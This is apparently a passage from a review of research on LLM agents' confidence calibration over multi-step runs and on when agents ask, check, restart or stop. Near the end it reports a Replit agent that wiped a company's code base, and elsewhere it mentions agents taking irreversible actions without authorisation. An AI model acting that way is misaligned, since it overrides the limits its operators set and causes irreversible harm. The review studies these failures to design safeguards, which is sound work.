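The agent was underconfident at the first step and badly overconfident at the last. These errors partly cancel when the steps are pooled, because a stated 50% is too low at step 1 and too high at step 5. This happens largely because different runs reach different steps. Runs that took exactly three steps succeeded 77% of the time, so the runs that continued were mostly ones that were going badly. The agent lowered its confidence in those runs, but not by enough.

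Recalibration can hide miscalibration at individual steps. Isotonic regression on all the checkpoints together reduced the TC-ECE to 0.028, but the gap at step 6 grew from 0.32 to 0.41. This happened because the method adjusts a given confidence, such as 45%, the same way at every step, and most of the data comes from early steps.

The figures for the late steps come from very few runs. Only two of the 15 runs that reached step 6 succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2% to 40%. Across steps 4 to 6, the average gap is 0.29, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.42. So this agent is overconfident in its late steps, though the size of the overconfidence at any single step is uncertain.

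Small groups of runs also inflate ECE, because even perfectly calibrated scores will differ from the observed success rate by chance. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated score with the same number of runs at each step. Its ECE at the worst step was typically 2.2 times the pooled figure, almost the same as the 2.3 times they measured for the real agent. Because the worst ECE alone would not have revealed the drift, they recommend reporting the number of runs at every step and the signed gap between the scores and the observed success rate, which shows whether the scores are too high or too low.

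All four agents tested were overconfident late in the run. On the same HotpotQA questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident at every step, by 0.25 early on and by 0.61 late, though the late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. In ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B went from underconfident by 0.12 in the first ten steps to overconfident by 0.42 in the last ten. Llama-3.1-8B went from overconfident by 0.30 to overconfident by 0.83.

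In ALFWorld, a built-in planner can be used to check whether each action moved the agent further from its goal, so Lin and colleagues could find the first mistake in each run. On average, it came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. Both models' average confidence in that action was above 84%. The agents often undid the mistake, but at most one in ten of these runs succeeded, because doing so used up steps they needed later.

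### Counting steps

As with finished runs, a confidence score should be compared with a step count. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the step number alone. The table compares this regression's AUROC over all checkpoints with that of stated confidence.

| Agent and tasks | Stated confidence | Step number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.56 |
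| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.29 | 0.77 |

In ALFWorld, successful runs finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit, so an agent that is still working at step 40 will probably fail. Llama's confidence was misleading, because it tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, most runs took three steps, so the step number was little help in predicting failure. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was no better than guessing, and the model's stated confidence was a better predictor.

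A run's total length isn't known until the agent finishes, so a fair baseline can use only the steps taken so far. When Lin and colleagues added total length, the baseline's AUROC on HotpotQA rose from 0.56 to 0.65. For the same reason, a live system couldn't apply a threshold exactly halfway through a run, as the studies by Kaddour and Li and their colleagues did, and would have to use a step number or a share of the step limit instead.

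### Is the task hard, or is this attempt failing?

Suppose an agent tries an easy task and a hard task ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the easy task, always stating 90% confidence, and once on the hard task, always stating 10%. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.90. But the agent states the same confidence for successful and failed attempts at the same task, so the number can't help anyone decide which of those attempts to stop.

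Recognising hard tasks can still help in deciding which model to use or whether to attempt a task at all, as *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out. Stopping a run early requires knowing that this particular attempt is going badly, because repeated attempts at the same task often end differently. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, ran coding agents on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, with five runs of each. In 42% of cases, the same agent with the same settings submitted an answer in time in some runs but not in others.

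*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, by Ashutosh Hathidara, separates the two abilities. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, at every step in ALFWorld, its chance of completing the task. The agent attempted each training task six times, and each attempt's outcome was the label for all its steps. The training reward used the Brier score, as RLCR does for single answers.

The table gives AUROCs for the first three steps of each run, before training and after training with four versions of the reward.

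| What the AUROC compares | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Different tasks, by their average confidence | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |

Training mainly helped the agent recognise sooner which tasks it would fail. When Hathidara compared the trained and untrained agents on the same tasks, no version was better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one. Most tasks ended the same way every time, which left only 7 to 13 for this comparison, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The trained agent was better at recognising hard tasks as early as the first step, before it had received any feedback on its actions. Training raised the AUROC at that step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

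Calibration improved far more, with ECE over all steps falling from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. But much of this improvement came from learning that success was rare. The agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because the roughly 20% of runs that succeeded were short. Stating 6% at every step would have given an ECE near zero.

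Step position was again a strong baseline. Across all steps in the untrained agent's runs, ranking earlier steps above later ones gave an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for stated confidence. After training, confidence scored 0.74 to 0.80 and position 0.83 to 0.85. Position has almost no predictive value within the first three steps, so those steps are a better test of foresight.

In a separate experiment, Hathidara trained the model on recorded runs from ALFWorld, TextWorld (text adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online shop). The baseline here used the step number and the length of the agent's output.

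| AUROC over all steps | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence before training | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Confidence after training | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Step number and output length | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for both | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The baseline, which doesn't use the agent's confidence, was better on two of the three. The last row removes whatever the step number and length could predict, and the remainder is still better than guessing. So training did add information, but less than the second row suggests. The recorded runs can't show whether that information is about the task or the particular attempt, because each task was run only once.

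There is weak evidence that agents can learn to judge attempts. When Hathidara trained an agent on live TextWorld games, its AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps. But the untrained agent left out its confidence more often, so it is unclear whether the gain came from better judgment or more complete replies.

Probes may signal failure earlier than stated confidence does. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that simple probes on a model's activations could predict failure from the first round of interaction, much earlier than methods that monitor only the agent's visible behavior. The agent has done very little by then, so the probes may mostly be detecting hard tasks. Testing them on repeated attempts at the same task would show whether they detect anything besides difficulty.

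### Why results at the end of a run disagree

The confidence that agents stated at the end of a run had an average AUROC of 0.85 for Li and colleagues' research agents, but only 0.51 to 0.58 when Kaddour and colleagues had agents review finished patches. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A BrowseComp question contains several clues, so an agent that finds a person who fits all of them has good reason to be confident. The average AUROC was 0.89 on BrowseComp, compared with 0.79 on Humanity's Last Exam, where answers are often harder to check. A patch can look right to a reviewer and still fail a test. Confidence was more informative on other programming work, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of the command-line tasks.

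The choice of judge may matter as much. Li and colleagues used the confidence of the agent that did the work, which still had its searches or the output of its commands in its context. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer saw the patch but not the difficulties the coding agent had, and it couldn't run the code. Having both kinds of judge rate the same runs would show how much the choice matters.

The studies also measure confidence at different points in a run. The agent commits to an answer at the last step, so rating that step is much like rating a single answer. A late step also covers a different set of runs from the last step. Lin and colleagues' step 6 includes only runs that were still going after five steps, most of which failed, while Li and colleagues' last step also includes runs that succeeded quickly. An AUROC of 0.85 at the last step therefore gives little reason to expect a useful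 warning at step 20 of a run that may continue to step 80.

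## Deciding when an agent should ask, check, stop or start again

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of opening the wrong file and a 10% chance of emailing a confidential report to the wrong person. A well-calibrated confidence score would be 90% in both cases, but the agent can close the file, and nobody can take back the email. Even a reliable warning, which is rare partway through a run, therefore isn't enough to decide whether to intervene, because the decision also depends on how much harm the mistake would do and how much of that harm an intervention could prevent.

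The expected gain from intervening, compared with continuing, is

gain = p × r × L − c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, r is the share of such mistakes that the intervention corrects, L is the loss from an uncorrected mistake, and c is the cost of intervening. Suppose that a question to the user costs 2 and always corrects the mistake.

| Action | Chance of a mistake | Loss | Gain from asking |
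|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | 10% | 1 | 0.1 × 1 − 2 = −1.9 |
| Email a confidential report | 10% | 200 | 0.1 × 200 − 2 = +18 |

It is worth asking before sending the email whenever the risk of a mistake is above 1%, but never before opening the file, because asking would be worse than the mistake. Chow's rule makes the same comparison for single answers, but an agent's possible loss changes from step to step, so one confidence threshold for the whole run will be wrong for many steps. Some interventions also turn right actions into wrong ones, which reduces the gain from intervening.

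### Comparing the agent's options

An agent usually has more options than asking or continuing. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, distinguish four: asking the user, searching for information, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. They value each option as

value = chance of success − λ × interaction cost − η × chance of a critical error

A critical error here is an irreversible action the agent takes without the required authorisation. The developer chooses the weights λ and η.

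Ordinary records of agent runs don't show what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Liu, Jiao and colleagues therefore copied a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, forced each available kind of action for one turn, and let the original agent finish. They used the 3,115 outcomes to train a small controller to choose the kind of action. The controller raised some agents' overall scores by up to 0.0575, but worked best when it handed control back after choosing the same kind of action three times in a row. Forcing the agent to ask a single question offered little protection. About 4% of the runs that followed still contained a critical error, presumably because the original agent was back in control on the next turn.

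A question is valuable only if the answer could change what the agent does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this principle into a method called REVOIR. REVOIR lists several things the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to a possible question, and estimates how much better the agent's next action would be with that reply. The agent asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

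REVOIR can also allow for corrections after the agent acts. Suppose a customer asks for "a later flight", and the agent assigns a 60% probability to the evening flight and 40% to the next morning's. The right booking is worth 10 points, a wrong one is worth nothing, and asking a question subtracts 1 point. Booking the evening flight at once is worth 6 points on average, and asking first is worth 9. But if the customer can change a wrong booking and lose only 0.5 points, booking at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 9.8, so the agent shouldn't ask. If a change subtracts 5 points, booking at once is worth 8, so the agent should ask first.

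On simulated cooking tasks with hidden user preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included example users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, and it asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. On ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer, while the other methods asked more often. A language model simulated the user in all these tests, and real users may be less patient or less clear.

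### Reflecting during the run or starting again

Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (AUQ), the method by Zhang and colleagues that keeps the agent's doubts in its log, also holds back an action during the run if the agent's stated confidence in it is below a threshold, usually 0.8 or higher. The model then proposes three replacements that address its stated concerns. The system scores each distinct action by adding up the confidence of the replacements that propose it and dividing by three.

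Suppose two replacements are "open the fridge", with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, and the third is "open the cabinet", with 0.95. The fridge has the higher score, 0.57 compared with 0.32 for the cabinet, but it is still below the threshold. An agent that was working from only its last few steps therefore loads its full log and reflects again.

The table shows success rates on ALFWorld's household tasks and WebShop's online shopping tasks.

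| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Keeping doubts in the log | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Sampling several times and voting | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflecting when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| AUQ (log and reflection) | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Voting, which doesn't use a confidence score, achieved more than half of AUQ's gain on both benchmarks. On ALFWorld, AUQ turned failure into success on 14.3% of tasks and success into failure on 3.6%, a net gain of 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues describe these figures as shares of the original failures and successes, but they match the reported gain only as shares of all tasks. Reflection often raised confidence more in failed runs than in successful ones, partly because the successful runs started with high confidence. A wrong plan can therefore pass the confidence threshold after reflection.

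AUQ may not suit small models, which Zhang and colleagues say are worse at expressing uncertainty. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested AUQ on choosing whether to call a tool, ask, answer directly or decline. Accuracy fell from 69% to 56% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 45% to 34% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

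A method called BrowseConf instead waits until the agent has finished. If the agent's final confidence is below a threshold, BrowseConf restarts the task and tells the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Li and colleagues compared AUQ with a version of BrowseConf that had a threshold of 0.9 and allowed up to ten attempts, using two models on three sets of research questions. For a similar number of steps, BrowseConf was more accurate than AUQ in all six comparisons, and each further attempt raised its accuracy.

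The timing of the signal probably explains much of this. With a threshold of 90%, 36% of the runs flagged halfway would have succeeded anyway, compared with 12% of those flagged at the end. Restarting raises accuracy only if the new attempts succeed more often than that. The average success rate was 38%, and flagged questions are probably harder than average, so restarting halfway would raise accuracy little, or even lower it.

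The comparison's baseline was an agent with no intervention, so it doesn't show how much of BrowseConf's gain came from the confidence score and how much from extra attempts. It also tested AUQ on research questions, where even Zhang and colleagues had found only a small benefit. In their tests on research reports, AUQ scored 52.0 for quality with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 50.6 for the system they added it to.

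Restarting works for research because searching and reading don't change the web. A booking agent that finishes with low confidence may already have paid for a ticket, and a second attempt could buy another. A coding agent can restart safely if it works on a copy of the project that the system then discards, but not if it has already changed a live database. The decision to intervene therefore has to come before the first irreversible step. Confidence halfway through a run was also more informative on command-line tasks, so reflection may be more useful there, but Li and colleagues didn't compare the two methods on such tasks.

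### Asking the user or checking the facts

KnowNo, the 2023 method by Ren, Dixit and colleagues described earlier, is an early example of turning uncertainty into questions. A robot using it asks a person for help whenever the conformal threshold leaves more than one possible action. The guarantee covers whole tasks but doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so the threshold is the same whether the robot is putting a bowl on a shelf or a metal bowl in a microwave. A developer could set a stricter error limit for dangerous tasks, but a 1% limit would need at least 99 labelled tasks of that kind. KnowNo also relies on the person knowing the right answer, and many of an agent's doubts are about things the user doesn't know either.

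*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classified 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service conversations by where the relevant information was. It was in the company's systems or rules in 89% of cases and had to come from the user in the other 11%. For example, an airline's agent has to ask what a customer means by "later", but it should look up the ticket number itself.

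Their method, PROUR, tells the two apart by sampling five interpretations of the user's goal and estimating which action the agent would take under each. It then splits the total uncertainty into disagreement between the interpretations and the average uncertainty within them, much as the earlier formula did with models.

If one interpretation of a request leads the agent to search tonight's flights and another leads it to search tomorrow's, only the user can say which is right. If the agent is unsure under every interpretation whether the fare allows changes, it should check the fare rules. When disagreement between interpretations is high, PROUR asks the user first, because the answer may determine which facts to check. Its checks only read data, so they can't change a booking.

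The table shows success rates on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| What the agent can do when unsure | Retail | Airline | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added help | 16.8% | 18.0% | 28.9 |
| Ask the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 23.2 |
| Check the facts | 15.7% | 30.0% | 30.7 |
| Either, chosen by a prompted model | 23.5% | 28.0% | 23.4 |
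| Either, chosen by PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 21.3 |

Having both options worked best on average. PROUR scored about 2.4 points higher than prompting a model to choose, but with so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance.

Having the agent state two numbers at every step takes less computation. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, asked agents to rate their confidence in the next action and, separately, how incomplete the request was. The incompleteness rating runs from 0 (complete) to 1 (critical details missing), and the agent asks the user for the missing details at 0.5 or above. Half the tasks in the test lacked details such as a product's colour or where to put an object.

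With this prompt, the agents identified incomplete requests better than with prompts for a single confidence number. Their average F1 across five models, which combines the share of questions that were needed with the share of incomplete requests they asked about, was about 0.46 on shopping tasks and 0.68 on household tasks. But an agent that asked about every task would have an F1 of about 0.67, because half its questions would be needed and it would miss no incomplete request. By this measure, the agents did worse than they would have by always asking on shopping tasks, and barely better on household tasks. GPT-5.1 asked about only 11% of the incomplete shopping requests. The extra instructions may also have distracted the agents slightly, since average task success was 27.0%, compared with 28.6% for the simplest prompt.

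### When a question helps, and how often agents ask

An agent can also ask too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of delay on 84 tasks that each lacked some information. They disabled the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing information at set points in the run. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. MCP-Atlas tests the use of real software tools, in runs of 6 to 20 actions. "Goal" means the desired result was unclear, and "input" means the source of the data was missing.

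| Tasks and missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | From the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, information about the goal lost most of its value after the first action or two. Gulati and colleagues conclude in their summary that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results on SWE-Bench Pro's programming tasks contradict this. On those tasks, supplying the missing information 90% of the way through the run still raised success well above the level without it, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can undo other actions. Each row covers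 only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences between columns mean little.

Current models don't reliably ask early. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues gave three models incomplete instructions in 100 simulated office sessions each and let them ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with the first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but completed fewer sessions (3% compared with 11%). The models differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that the extra questions did harm.

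Models also rarely ask for clarification when they can't tell which object a person means. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and the model has to find and place it. GPT-4.1 asked after 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after 16.7%, although vague instructions led to errors 77% of the time. More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above "low".

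### Confident calls that do not fit the request

An uncertainty threshold won't make an agent ask when it is confident in a wrong action. In *T-Lens*, Malagnino, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B for the area of a triangle when its only tool calculated body-mass index. The model called the tool and entered the triangle's height as a person's height. Its uncertainty was too low to trigger a flag.

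Their method, T-Lens, uses the model's activations to get a second signal of whether any available tool suits the request. It starts with words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" and their opposites, and uses a mapping between words and activations to find the direction that separates the two groups. It then splits this direction into one part that reflects general uncertainty and another that reflects whether the tool fits. For each call, T-Lens measures the activations along both parts, adds the average token entropy, and withholds the call if the total is too high. It sets the threshold using a sample of calls for requests that need a tool, and doesn't need examples of bad calls.

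On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, T-Lens stopped 52% of unsuitable calls while blocking 5% of necessary ones. Token entropy stopped 35% of unsuitable calls while blocking the same share of necessary ones. The explanations from T-Lens also helped identify which withheld calls were unsuitable. When the listed reasons included poor fit, 76% of the withheld calls were unsuitable, compared with 51% when the only reasons were entropy, general uncertainty or conflicting evidence.

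T-Lens still let through nearly half of the unsuitable calls, and 83% of them on another benchmark, MetaTool. It checks only whether the agent should call a tool at all, so it isn't designed to catch a call that uses the right tool with the wrong details, such as an email sent to the wrong address. Like a probe, it needs access to the model's activations.

Training can make confident mistakes more common. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to make better decisions about when to use tools, and its accuracy rose from 69% to 72%. But the share of its wrong decisions that had low uncertainty also rose, from 34.5% to 70.2%. When they added a reward for keeping wrong decisions more uncertain than right ones, accuracy reached 81% and right and wrong decisions were easier to tell apart.

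### Checks, permissions and undo

Models make some mistakes with high confidence, so a developer needs safeguards that apply whatever the confidence score is. These can depend on the possible effects of the action.

| Action | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking up a booking | Access only to the data the task needs |
| Reversible change | Editing code | A saved copy, and tests before the change goes live |
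| Irreversible, limited harm | Buying a ticket | A spending limit, and a program that compares the date and name with the request |
| Irreversible, serious harm | Deleting a customer database | No permission for the agent to do it alone |

An agent's read access needs limits too, because the agent may later quote a confidential file to someone else. The concern in the last row is realistic. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about an agent from the coding company Replit that wiped a company's code base during a test run. Denying the agent permission to delete the code would have prevented this however confident the agent was, while a confidence threshold would have worked only if the agent had been unsure.

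An independent check should use different information from the agent's own judgment. If the agent misread 12 July as 12 June, a second model that reads only the agent's summary will miss the error because the summary consistently gives the June date. A program that compares the booking with the customer's original message can catch it. Suppose one check misses 36% of mistakes and another misses 50%. If they miss mistakes independently, 18% get past both, but if they tend to miss the same ones, up to 36% do.

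Requiring a person's approval before every change can make an agent's runs longer. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested SABER, a method that requests the user's consent before such changes, on the same customer-service tasks. Average success rose from 17.4% to 20.9%, but runs took 34 steps instead of 29. The main reason to request consent is to prevent harm, which success rates don't measure.

Approval also helps only if the person can see what they are approving. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded turns from the puzzle task. People who saw only the model's usual message accepted 78% of wrong placements. When the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt about wrong choices, people accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones. But the researchers knew which placements were wrong when they added the doubt. Adding it based on the model's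 own uncertainty could do more harm than good. An approval request should therefore show the exact recipient, amount or file, which helps even when the agent's confidence score is wrong.

Making an action reversible can remove the need to ask. In the email example, the gain from asking was 18 because a mistake would mean a loss of 200. If the system holds each message for ten minutes and the sender notices and cancels nine out of ten wrong ones, the expected loss from a mistake falls to 20. The gain from asking is then 0.1 × 20 − 2 = 0, even though the agent is no more likely to choose the right person.
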